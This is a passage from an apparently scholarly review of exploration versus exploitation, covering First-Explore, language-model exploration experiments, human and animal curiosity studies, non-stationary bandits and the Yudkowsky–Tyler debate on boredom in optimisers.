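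After training, the system tries different numbers of exploration episodes, k, on new problems and keeps the value that gives the highest total reward, including what the agent loses while exploring. The agent then explores for k episodes and exploits for the rest. This is explore-then-commit with a learned explorer in place of a fixed number of pulls of each arm.

Norman and Clune designed the method for problems where exploring costs reward at first and pays off only if the agent then exploits reliably. They show why a single policy fails on such problems with a game called Dark Treasure Rooms. The agent moves around a grid that it can't see, which contains hidden objects worth anything from −4 to 2, with all values equally likely. An unknown object is worth −1 on average. One object in three has a positive value, and those are worth 1 on average. If the agent goes back to a positive object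 with probability p in each of the nine remaining episodes, and otherwise stays away, then trying an unknown object is worth

−1 + 9 × (1/3) × p × 1 = 3p − 1.

A perfect exploiter has p = 1 and gains 2. But exploring lowers total reward if p is below one third, which is likely at the start of training, when the agent acts more or less at random. With p = 0.2, each new object lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 on average. Training on total reward therefore teaches the agent to stop looking for objects. It then finds nothing to return to, so p never improves.

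A single policy is capable of the best behaviour, and it is trained on the right reward. It fails because exploring seems useless until the agent can exploit, and vice versa. First-Explore avoids this problem by not penalising the exploration policy for its losses.

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with three methods that train a single policy on total reward: RL², VariBAD and HyperX. Each bandit had ten arms, and the agent got 100 pulls. The first arm always gave a fixed reward, while the average rewards of the other arms varied around zero from bandit to bandit. The table gives average total rewards.

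| Method | Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | Bandit, first arm pays 0 | Treasure rooms, values −4 to 2 | Treasure rooms, values 0 to 2 | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |
| UCB1 | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |

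The two bandit columns are the best evidence for Norman and Clune's explanation. Raising the first arm's reward from 0 to 0.5 can only increase the reward available, yet RL²'s total fell by more than half. In four of five training runs, it learned to pull the first arm every time and earned exactly 50. First-Explore's total hardly changed. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit test because both did badly even when the first arm gave no reward, so deception can't be the only problem with these methods. First-Explore also beat the other methods in the versions without deception. Its network and training procedure differed from theirs, so splitting the policies may not explain its whole lead.

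First-Explore's small advantage over Thompson sampling is consistent with the proof that committing increases regret, because the proof concerns how regret grows in very long games, and this game lasts only 100 pulls. First-Explore earns almost nothing for about ten pulls, then switches sharply to a good arm. Thompson sampling ignores the horizon, so it may keep trying other arms when there is little time left to benefit.

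HyperX is the most relevant competing method because it adds a novelty bonus to the task reward and shrinks that bonus to zero during training. In the treasure rooms with objects that carried penalties, the bonus kept the agent moving at first, but as it faded the agent learned to stay still, even when trained ten times as long.

In Ray Maze, the agent navigates a maze with three goals by measuring its distance to the walls. Each goal has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, and the agent can collect only one per episode. Trying an unknown goal loses 0.4 on average, but the agent can return to a good goal, which adds an expected 0.3 for each later episode. The trial's expected net reward is therefore 0.5 with three episodes still to come, 0.2 with two, and −0.1 with one. The best plan is to explore in the first episode, explore again in the second only if the first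 goal was bad, and then stop exploring. This earns at most 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64. First-Explore earned 0.47, while RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot.

The explorer has weaknesses that an ideal planner wouldn't have. It learns to help only the next exploitation episode, so it doesn't explore in a way that makes later exploration easier. Norman and Clune compare the problem to searching a plain over four days, starting from the centre every morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain, but the searcher then has to cross old ground on every later day. The explorer also ignores the harm it does while exploring. A robot chef trained this way could damage the kitchen while trying out a recipe, because the penalty for the damage wouldn't affect its training.

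Norman and Clune's two policies, the explorer and the exploiter, share a single neural network except for its final layer, which turns the network's internal calculations into actions. Both policies therefore use almost everything the system learns about a problem.

### Language models that explore before they act

Language-model agents raise the same question, since developers often train them with a reward for completing tasks. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well such agents explore when they have no task. They put every agent in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and told it to learn as much as it could in up to 100 steps per world. They scored it by coverage, the share of a list of locations, objects and possible actions that it discovered. They generated the list automatically from the program that runs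 each world.

They then gave each agent's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured whether the notes helped it to complete tasks.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's task success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
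| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks alone made both small models worse at exploring. In one bedroom, a task-trained model looked around once and reported that it had finished. In its notes, it listed the furniture and some general facts about households, and wrote that it needed to explore more.

This isn't necessarily a failure by the standards of the persistence test, since the model had no task and its training had never rewarded it for preparing for a later one. But a task followed in the second part of the experiment, and the small model did slightly worse with the task-trained models' notes than with no notes. The task-trained models had learned to seek reward only in the situation they had trained on. The ideal planner described earlier would have explored, because it would have accounted for the coming task.

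Ye and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of task attempts, rewarded for success, and exploration attempts, rewarded for coverage. There were five task attempts for every exploration attempt. They tested the models both on tasks alone and in a procedure they call Explore-then-Act, where the model explores first, writes a summary, and then receives its task along with the summary. These are Qwen3-4B's average success rates across the three worlds:

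| Training | Task only | Explore, then act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The model trained on both exploration and tasks beat the one trained only on tasks by 6 percentage points with an exploration phase and by 3.3 points without one. Much of the benefit therefore came from how exploration training changed the model's ordinary behaviour.

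An analysis of failed attempts suggests how exploration training helps. The task-trained model repeated an action 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the model trained on both tasks and exploration repeated itself 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of its errors. In one kitchen, a task-trained model kept trying to cool a mug with a fridge it wasn't standing at, until it ran out of steps. A model that has practised exploring may be more likely to use a failed action as information and try something different.

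The proportion of exploratory attempts in training matters, as does the value of λ. In the household world, success after an exploration phase was 84% with task training alone and 93% when one training attempt in six was exploratory. It fell to 73% when five in six were exploratory, and to 54% with exploration training alone. Mixing whole attempts avoids adding two rewards within a single attempt, but the designer still has to choose how much exploration the model should practise.

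Coverage also isn't a neutral measure of curiosity, because the agent learns to collect what the designer expects later tasks to need. The procedure that builds the list filters it for relevance, and in the household world it contains the objects that the tasks involve. In these tests, as with DREAM, the steps an agent spends exploring don't count against its success on the task. Ye and colleagues note that real environments are often too large to explore fully in advance, and they suggest that future agents should explore as a task requires.

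Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is the main evidence against the need for special training. With only an instruction to explore, it covered 89.5% of the list, and its notes raised the small model's success more than any other explorer's did. A sufficiently capable model can evidently switch between exploring and doing a task when its instructions change. This suggests that the small models explore poorly because of their own limits and training, not because of a limit of single policies in general. But it doesn't show that training on task reward alone is enough, because Anthropic hasn't published the full details of how it trained Opus 4.5, and that training may well have rewarded gathering information.

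### The sense in which each explorer is separate

These systems differ most clearly in what they reward the explorer for.

| System | Explorer's reward | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled RL | Task reward plus novelty | Separate |
| Rezan's purest version | Time since an action was last tried | Separate |
| DREAM | Information that the exploiter needs | Separate |
| First-Explore | The exploiter's later reward | Shared, except for the final layer |
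| Explore-then-Act | Coverage of a list | Shared |

All five methods have a separate learning signal for exploration, and in DREAM, First-Explore and Explore-then-Act, the trained agent also explores in a separate phase when it runs. Separate parameters don't seem essential, since First-Explore does well with almost none. A learner does benefit from a signal that doesn't penalize exploration while the exploiter is still incompetent. This supports separating the two in training, but it doesn't affect the argument from the Bellman equation, which is about the best plan rather than how a network could learn it.

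Adding a room full of unfamiliar objects that can never affect the task would test whether any of the explorers has a separate terminal value. DREAM's explorer would have no reason to enter, because the ideal code leaves the room out and each step carries a penalty c. First-Explore's explorer would get no lasting credit for entering, because nothing in the room could help the exploiter. It wouldn't avoid the room either, since wasted steps hurt it only if they take time from something useful. In Explore-then-Act, whether the explorer has a reason to enter depends on whether the room is on the designer's list.

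The explorer in Decoupled RL would enter the room because it was new, then stop visiting as its bonus faded. Rezan's purest explorer would keep returning, because its bonus for each action grows the longer it goes without taking that action, whether or not anything has changed. In a fixed world it would go on checking the room long after it had nothing left to learn there, so it has its own objective, but not one of gaining information. In both cases the designer judges the system by the exploiter's reward, and the explorer's visits to the room are a side effect of a bonus meant to serve the task.

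## Whether people and animals explore for reward or for information itself

Psychologists can't look up what reward a person or a pigeon receives for exploring, as an engineer can with a program, so they have to infer from behaviour why people and animals explore. Under the persistence test, anyone who explores only to earn more later should stop when what they learn can no longer be useful. People do explore less in experiments that remove the later choices in which information would help. But in other experiments, many people and animals still give something up to get information that could never help them.

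### Fewer choices left, less exploration

The horizon task comes from *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014). A player chooses between two slot machines that give between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's rewards vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two averages differ by 4 to 30 points. The player makes the first four choices as instructed and then has either one free choice or six. A player with one free choice has no later chance to use what they learn from it, as in the last round of the two-arm game.

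The instructed choices solve a problem with ordinary bandit tasks. People mostly play the machine that has paid well, so they know most about the machine they like best, and it's hard to tell whether reward or information is guiding them. In the horizon task, the instructed choices show the player either two payouts from each machine or three from one and one from the other, regardless of how well the machines pay. The researchers then analyse only the first free choice.

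In *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), 31 Princeton students each played 320 games in which they chose between two machines. They were more willing to pick the machine they had seen only once when they had six choices ahead than when they had fewer. With six ahead, they picked it half the time even when its payout had been 8 points below the other machine's average. They also followed the difference in payouts less closely. Of the 30 students analyzed, 25 gave the less familiar machine a larger bonus when they had more choices ahead, and 28 chose more randomly. Both directed and random exploration therefore increased when students could use the information in later choices.

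A reward-seeker would also explore more with a longer horizon, but the students seem to have explored more than reward alone would justify. Geana calculated the best possible bonus for the less familiar machine and found that the students' bonus was larger. By a rough calculation, if that machine is 8 points behind and the player has no other clues, it has about a 19% chance of being the better one, and choosing it loses 8 points on average. Even if that choice revealed the exact gap between the machines, knowing it would gain the player only about 5 points over the remaining five choices. The students may have valued information for more than the points it could earn them, or they may have thought the payouts were noisier than they were, which would make another try more valuable.

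The students also chose somewhat randomly when they had only one free choice, although the best policy involves no randomness. As with epsilon-greedy, this randomness doesn't show that they wanted information.

Other results also suggest that people explore for later reward. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards in which people could either bet or observe. They observed more when they wrongly believed that the winning bet changed over time. Given that belief, it made sense to keep checking. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found a link between how people value delayed rewards and how much they seek information. We would expect this link if people want the information for later use.

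### Two uncertainty signals and one choice

In 2018 the psychologist Samuel Gershman showed that directed and random exploration depend on different kinds of uncertainty. He and his colleagues later repeated the experiment with 31 people in a brain scanner (Tomov, Truong et al., 2020, *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*). Players chose between two options, each labelled "safe" or "risky". A safe option paid the same amount every time, while a risky option's payout varied around an average that the player had to learn.

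When one option was risky and the other safe, people leaned towards the risky one. When both were risky, they followed the difference in expected payout less closely than when both were safe, although this second effect was weak in such a small group. The researchers described the choices with one formula:

P(choose option 1) = Φ( w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU ).

V is the difference in expected payout between the two options. RU, the relative uncertainty, is σ₁ − σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how unsure the player is about each option's average payout. TU, the total uncertainty, is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If σ₁ is 4 and σ₂ is 3, then RU is 1 and TU is 5. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability, and a sum of zero gives a probability of one half.

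The second term produces directed exploration, and the third makes choices more random as total uncertainty grows. All three weights were reliably above zero. Since w₁ was 0.166 and w₂ was 0.175, an extra point of uncertainty about an option attracted people about as much as an extra point of expected payout. Fan, Gershman and Phelps found the same two influences in studies with a total of 985 people, reported in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*.

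Brain imaging evidence on whether exploring and exploiting are separate depends on how choices are classified. In 2006 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues looked for areas of the cortex involved in exploratory decisions. They counted a choice as exploitation if the person took the option with the highest expected value, and as exploration otherwise, which puts deliberate searches and random lapses in the same category. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* therefore divides exploratory choices further, counting them as directed only if the person chose the option with the largest uncertainty bonus.

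Tomov and colleagues found that activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, followed relative uncertainty and predicted directed exploration. Activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex followed total uncertainty and predicted random exploration. They also cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the rostrolateral area affected directed but not random exploration, which is stronger evidence for the area's role than a correlation.

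The evidence doesn't clearly separate the two areas. When the researchers searched the whole brain, the effect in the first area was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It was clear only when they tested a spot that David Badre and colleagues had reported earlier. The second area responded to total uncertainty, but not significantly more than to relative uncertainty.

Even if both locations are right, they don't show that the brain has two policies. Activity in the motor cortex reflected a combination of expected payout and both kinds of uncertainty, so the separate calculations seem to feed into a single choice. UCB1 also calculates an average and a bonus separately, but it is one policy with one goal. Unlike Peterson and Verstynen's rule, the formula that best fits people's choices needs no switch between exploring and exploiting. The location of a signal also doesn't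 reveal its purpose, since even an animal that wants only food needs to know what it is uncertain about.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

The strongest evidence that information is valuable in itself comes from experiments where it has no use. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes one in which Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let macaque monkeys choose among three coloured targets by looking at them. Each choice led to a large or small drink of water. One target always produced a cue that showed which drink was coming, another did so half the time, and the third never did. The monkeys couldn't use the cue to change the size of the drink, but they strongly preferred the target that was always informative, and preferred the half-informative target to the uninformative one.

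Animals will also give up food for such cues. According to *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, pigeons prefer an option that gives an average of two food pellets, but signals in advance how much is coming, to one that always gives three. In *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) report that pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much food. If the other option gives food half the time, the bird gives up an average of four meals in every ten choices. People, monkeys, rats and mice have also shown a preference for advance information.

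These choices meet the first condition of the persistence test, because the animals seek information that can't increase their reward in the experiment. They don't test the second condition, that an agent should move on when it has nothing more to learn, because every new trial has an uncertain outcome for the cue to reveal.

But the animals may want something other than information. A light that always comes before food can become attractive in itself, so a pigeon may choose the informative option because it likes seeing that light, while largely ignoring the light that means no food. A related explanation is savouring, where an animal enjoys looking forward to a reward it knows is coming.

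The explanations make different predictions. An animal that wants to reduce its uncertainty should value a cue about food most when the chance of food is 50%. The cue then gives one bit of information, compared with an average of 0.47 bits when the chance is 10%. The animal should also want to know about bad outcomes, not just good ones.

The evidence differs between species. Ajuwon and colleagues report that people and monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain, as the information account predicts. Pigeons showed this pattern in one study but not in another, and they don't seem to seek cues that clearly signal only bad outcomes. Rats, however, prefer the informative option even when no noticeable signal announces food. Goldfish showed no preference for advance information, which suggests that ordinary conditioning isn't always enough to produce one. More than one mechanism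 may also operate in the same animal.

In people and macaques, midbrain dopamine neurons that represent the value of rewards such as food and water also represent the value of information. The brain seems to give information a value that it can weigh against the value of water, which looks more like a single policy with two objectives than two separate policies. This doesn't explain how information came to have that value.

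### What people study when nothing depends on it

Cues about the next reward are a narrow kind of information. People also spend weeks learning a language or a game, and must decide which activities are worth their time. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, using an online game about feeding monsters that 382 people played.

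The game had four families of monsters, and players had to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the answer depended on the only feature that varied, such as the size of a monster's flame. In the second, one feature mattered and another was irrelevant. In the third, the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the answer was random, so nobody could learn it. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players could choose any family for each of the next 250 rounds.

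The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could for a test at the end. The other 186 could do as they pleased.

| Family | Share of time, told of a test | Share of time, no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19% | 21% |
| Combination of two features | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

Many people challenged themselves without being given a goal. In the group with no goal, 52 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those preparing for the test. The models that best predicted which family a player would choose included learning progress, measured as the recent change in the player's success rate. Players also used their current success rate, which helped them avoid tasks that were too easy.

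The group preparing for a test spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, but it may also have been sensible preparation. Someone who expects questions on all four families has reason to practise the one they do worst at, until they realise its answers are random.

Other free-choice experiments have found similar behaviour. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people tended to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there. When they moved on, both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went. *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* reports that people progressed from easier games to harder ones without instructions or rewards, but also tried the hardest games when these were far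 beyond their skills.

These studies are better evidence of how people direct their curiosity than of how strong it is. The players in Ten and colleagues' study had to complete 250 rounds whatever they chose, so the group with no goal gave up nothing by picking a difficult family. If they would choose to learn only when they had nothing to lose, their preference for information is weaker than that of a starling that gives up most of its food for it.

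### Boredom and the cost of staying

People can be bored by a task that rewards them well, so boredom may show what they want besides reward. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, asked 25 students to predict numbers from 0 to 100, with more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around an average students could learn. In others the numbers were completely random, and in others still the screen showed the next number before the student guessed.

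The students were most bored when the screen gave them the answer and least bored when they could learn the pattern. If they had simply liked prediction error, the random games should have been the least boring. Games were generally less boring when the students' predictions improved more, but this improvement accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in average ratings.

In a second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another. Each game could last up to 100 rounds, and the session took about 50 minutes no matter how often they switched. The students earned a bonus for points, so they would have earned the most by staying in any game that showed the answers, but none of them stayed in one to the end. They spent longest in the games with a pattern to learn, even though their guesses there were less accurate.

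Geana and colleagues suggest that seeing more games could have helped the students recognise random games sooner and leave them. But the students could have learned this from the other games as they came up, without leaving the best-paid ones. More plausibly, they gave up points because copying numbers is tedious, and they may have wanted to escape the tedium more than they wanted information. They could earn at most $7 in bonuses, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have given up.

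Boredom also depends on what else a person could be doing. In a third experiment, 40 students played the horizon task for 20 minutes, knowing what they would do next. Those who were going to watch an interesting video found the slot machines more boring than did those who were going to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. This fits the idea that boredom reflects opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up by continuing. But picking a different slot machine couldn't make the video start any sooner, so the students seem to have applied a general feeling about their situation to choices it had no bearing on.

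Students who were more bored also explored more when they had six free choices. When they had only one, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Boredom may encourage exploration only when information is useful, but these results don't establish that, because a significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the two conditions differ.

Other evidence on boredom is mixed. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, cite some studies that link it to higher physical arousal and others that link it to lower. They suggest that boredom may only signal disengagement, and what happens next depends on whether the person is free to do something else.

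### Childhood, scouts and individual differences

People can also explore at one stage of life and use what they learned at another. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) use the example of someone who tries various pizza toppings, including some bad ones, and then eats only the good ones. Alison Gopnik has proposed that human childhood is similarly a protected period for exploring, before adults have to use what they know. A reward-seeker with a long life ahead would also explore most at the beginning, so children's curiosity doesn't require a separate desire for information.

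Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds favoured activities that were new or that they were getting better at. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports that people rely less on simple rules for exploring as they grow up, and *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* finds less random exploration in older adults. Some of the change with age may therefore be in how people explore rather than in how much they value information.

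A group can instead divide exploration and exploitation among its members. In a honeybee colony, some foragers scout for new flowers while others follow dances to flowers that their nestmates have found. As with the gamblers who shared their winnings, this division can increase the group's reward even if no scout values information for its own sake.

Adults of the same age also differ. Fan and colleagues found that people more prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety did less directed exploration. An average can therefore hide differences between people who seek uncertain options and people who avoid them.

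### A taste for information that evolved for reward

Pigeons' preference for information might get them more food in the wild, even though it seems irrational in the laboratory, where they give up food for information they can't use. For example, a bird might choose between two feeding places. Place X provides food half the time, but the bird has to wait ten seconds to find out whether any will appear. Place Y provides food only one time in ten, but the bird can tell after one second whether food is coming.

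If the bird has to wait the full ten seconds, as in the laboratory, X gives three meals a minute and Y gives 0.6. But if it can leave as soon as it gets bad news and try again, an average visit to Y lasts 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 seconds. Y then gives about 3.2 meals a minute, slightly more than X, although each visit is only a fifth as likely to end in a meal. In this extreme case, a one-second journey between visits would be enough to make X better again. If Y gave food three times in ten, it would still be better than X even with that journey.

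Leaving a good source of reward early can also be worthwhile if what is learned by moving on helps elsewhere. In *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) modelled an agent that visits a series of places with something in common. The longer it stays in one place, the better it predicts what will happen there and the more reward it gets, but it learns more about what the places share by moving on. In simulations, an agent that took this into account learned the common pattern faster than one that stayed as long as possible. With some settings, it also got more reward than an agent that considered only its reward in the current place.

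In a game based on the model, an archer with 150 arrows faces seven waves of up to 35 minions. Each minion is worth one point, and the overlord at the end is worth 30, but the archer gets only one shot at him. The average position of the minions in each wave gives a clue to where he will appear. An archer who shoots at every minion runs out of arrows in the fifth wave. One who spreads the arrows over all seven waves can estimate the overlord's position with a typical error about 15% smaller, because shooting at minions in two more waves gives more information than shooting at extra minions in the same wave.

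Geana and colleagues suggest that evolution, or experience while growing up, may have given people a general bias towards exploring because exploring is usually useful in a complex world. This bias would sometimes lower their reward in an artificial task where information has no use, just as a liking for sugar can be harmful where sweets are plentiful.

This may explain why curiosity exists without making it a calculation of reward, as with Peterson and Verstynen's agent. Pigeons and starlings learn what the cues mean over repeated trials, so they also have a chance to learn that the cues never help them get more food. If they kept recalculating the value of information, they should lose interest. Their continued preference suggests that either the information or the good-news signal has become rewarding in itself. People in the horizon task adjust when they have fewer choices left, so they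 can take the usefulness of information into account, but they may also value it beyond its usefulness.

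## What agents that explore for its own sake do in the long run

A person who overvalues information loses only a few points in a short session with two slot machines. For an agent that makes millions of choices, the same preference could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on its environment. Once the agent has little left to learn, it may act just like one that seeks only reward. In a changing environment, even an agent that seeks only reward may have good reason never to stop exploring.

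### Three agents on an unchanging bandit

In the earlier game, arm A has a known 0.6 chance of giving a reward of 1, and B's chance is unknown. If B's true chance is 0.5, each pull of B earns an average of 0.1 less than a pull of A.

The Bayesian planner, with a discount of 0.9, permanently stops choosing B once B's index falls below 0.6. Half the time this happens after a single pull. A KL-UCB agent keeps returning to B, but its share of exploratory choices falls from about a third over the first thousand rounds to one in a million over a billion rounds.

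A curious agent adds λ units of reward for each bit it learns about B's chance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, calculate that after n pulls of an arm like B, the expected information from one more pull is proportional to 1/n. When successes and failures are roughly equal, this information is about 0.72/n bits. A curious agent that looks one pull ahead stops pulling B when λ × 0.72/n drops below the gap of 0.1, after about 7.2λ pulls, or about 720 pulls if λ = 100.

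| Agent | Pulls of B in 1,000 rounds | In a million | In a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian planner, discount 0.9 | usually a few | no more | no more |
| KL-UCB | 340 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Reward plus 100 per bit | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Information alone | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

After a few million rounds, the KL-UCB agent has explored more than the curious one, although its only goal is reward. A larger λ makes the curious agent explore for longer, but it still stops eventually, because there is less and less left to learn while A keeps giving reward. The agent in the last row has no goal except information, and it can learn nothing from A, so it never leaves B. It stays even after a million pulls, when it expects to gain less than a millionth of a bit from the next one.

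A curious agent that also wants reward can explore forever if there is always something new to learn. Suppose we replace B with the unlimited bag of coins, which give no reward and each have their own unknown bias. The first toss of a new coin gives 0.28 bits. With λ = 2, that is worth 0.56, so the agent always takes A. With λ = 3, it is worth 0.84, so the agent tosses a new coin every round and never gets any reward. Here, a small difference in how much two agents value information permanently changes what they do.

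The other way to explore forever is to have a bonus that doesn't fade with learning, like that of Rezan's purest explorer.

### When the world changes

Reward alone can justify endless exploration if the arms' payouts change. *Generalized non-stationary bandits* (2021) describes the switching bandit as arguably the simplest and most popular model of such changes. In it, each arm's average payout stays constant for a while and then jumps without warning.

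*Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) uses an example without randomness. Put in terms of reward, arm A always gives 0.5, while arm B gives 0 until some unannounced round and 1 after that. A single pull of B after the change would reveal it, but an agent that has stopped pulling B never notices.

The agent therefore has to decide how often to check. Each check of B loses 0.5 while B still pays nothing. If the agent checks every m rounds, it discovers the change m/2 rounds late on average, and loses 0.5 in each of those rounds. Suppose B stays at 0 for an average of 10,000 rounds. The average loss per round is then about

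0.5/m + 0.5 × (m/2)/10,000,

which is lowest when m is about 141. An agent that wants only reward should check B about once every 141 rounds, and it should go on doing so for as long as the world behaves this way. Its share of exploratory choices doesn't fall to zero.

If the arms change Γ times in T rounds, the total loss from this kind of checking is proportional to √(ΓT). *Tracking the Best Expert* proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee slower growth.

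Some algorithms have such checks built in. ArmSwitch, from *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022), sorts arms into good and bad but keeps a list of "exploration obligations", which set how much it must still test each bad arm. The designers added these because the algorithm would otherwise miss a bad arm that had become good.

Gradual change has a similar effect. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) describes a second trade-off, between remembering and forgetting. Old results help the agent estimate an arm's payout but go out of date, so it has reason to discard some and explore more. Even if the total change is limited, worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T in a fixed world. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000 over a million rounds. If the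 total change grows in proportion to T, no policy can bring its average regret per round down to zero.

So an agent that is still exploring after a million rounds doesn't necessarily like information. The persistence test still works if the change can't affect reward, for instance if B's chance of paying drifts unpredictably but never rises above 0.5. A reward-seeker that knows this limit never checks B, while an agent that likes information enough keeps checking it.

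### Whether an efficient agent gets bored

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, concluded from this difference in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that losing boredom would remove most of the value of the future, as would losing sympathy or consciousness.

His example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of effort into finding better ways to collect resources and make paperclips. At every stage it repeats the best method it has found so far, without getting bored. As further search brings smaller improvements, it spends less time searching and more time producing. It may not even use trial and error if it can compare methods by thinking about them.

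Yudkowsky says people are different because we want novelty for itself, even though boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore. He compares this to people who use birth control but still enjoy sex. He adds that we want novelty only at a middle level of abstraction. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their mind when the evidence changes, and slightly different colours don't make a video game level new. Aliens without this kind of boredom might spend their civilisation's whole existence replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had ever found.

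Tim Tyler, a commenter on the essay, replied that boredom is useful to any optimiser. He defined boredom as a tendency not to keep sampling the same part of a search space, which an efficient searcher needs whenever most of the space is unexplored. In his view, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which nothing is left to explore.

Tyler is right that the answer depends on the search space, and two versions of the paperclip machine show how much. Each version runs for a million rounds. In each round, the machine can either make paperclips with its best known method or make none and search for a better method.

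In one version, each search finds a method whose output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the machine's best method so far produces b, another search raises the best output by (1 − b)²/2 on average. With nearly a million rounds left, a search is worth a lost round of production as long as b is below about 0.9986. Reaching that level takes about 700 searches on average. The machine then repeats one method for more than 999,000 rounds, as Yudkowsky predicts.

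In the other version, output has no ceiling, and each search has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doubling it. A search now loses b and gains an average of 0.001 × b for every remaining round of production, so searching is worthwhile when more than 1,000 rounds of production remain. This machine has the same goal as the one that settled down, but it searches almost the whole time and makes paperclips only at the end.

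Yudkowsky therefore has to assume that useful discoveries eventually run out, or at least become too small to be worth the search. This seems likely for a simple goal in a world with finite resources. Tyler has to assume the opposite, that many useful improvements remain to be found for as long as anyone cares about. Even if he is right, his agent explores only where it expects better results for its goal, so a machine that keeps discovering new ways to make paperclips still has no reason to invent music.

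According to a 2011 report by Tyler, Yudkowsky accepted in a recording that an ideal Bayesian agent would have its own solution to the explore-exploit trade-off, but thought that solution would lead to a future people would find boring and worthless. Tyler objected that this was more an assertion than an argument. He also pointed out that human boredom depends on the activity, since people mostly don't get bored of food or sex, which suggests that boredom is at least partly instrumental.

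"Worthless" is an ethical judgment that no theorem about bandits can settle. One commenter defended it on the grounds that being interesting is part of what "good" means, so asking why a boring future is bad is like asking why water is H₂O. Another did not object to a future of endless, unvarying pleasure once people had met their other moral obligations.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's claim about people. He wrote that many seem happy to go on succeeding in the same way year after year, and that when they want something new, such as a car, they often want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Yudkowsky answered that their lives look repetitive only from a distance, since they don't eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema.

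This answer shows that people want variety, which isn't quite the same as wanting to learn. Someone could rotate the same seven dinners for life and never get bored. Other readers argued about people who play one racing game thousands of times. Perhaps these players notice finer details each time, or find enough novelty in their human opponents. But as one reader pointed out, calling a repeat viewing of the same film novel stretches the word far beyond its usual meaning.

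If Hanson is right, an efficient optimiser would still settle into repetition, but fewer people would mind. The students who quit games that paid well but bored them give Yudkowsky's view some support, unless they were only escaping tedium.

### Agents that want only knowledge

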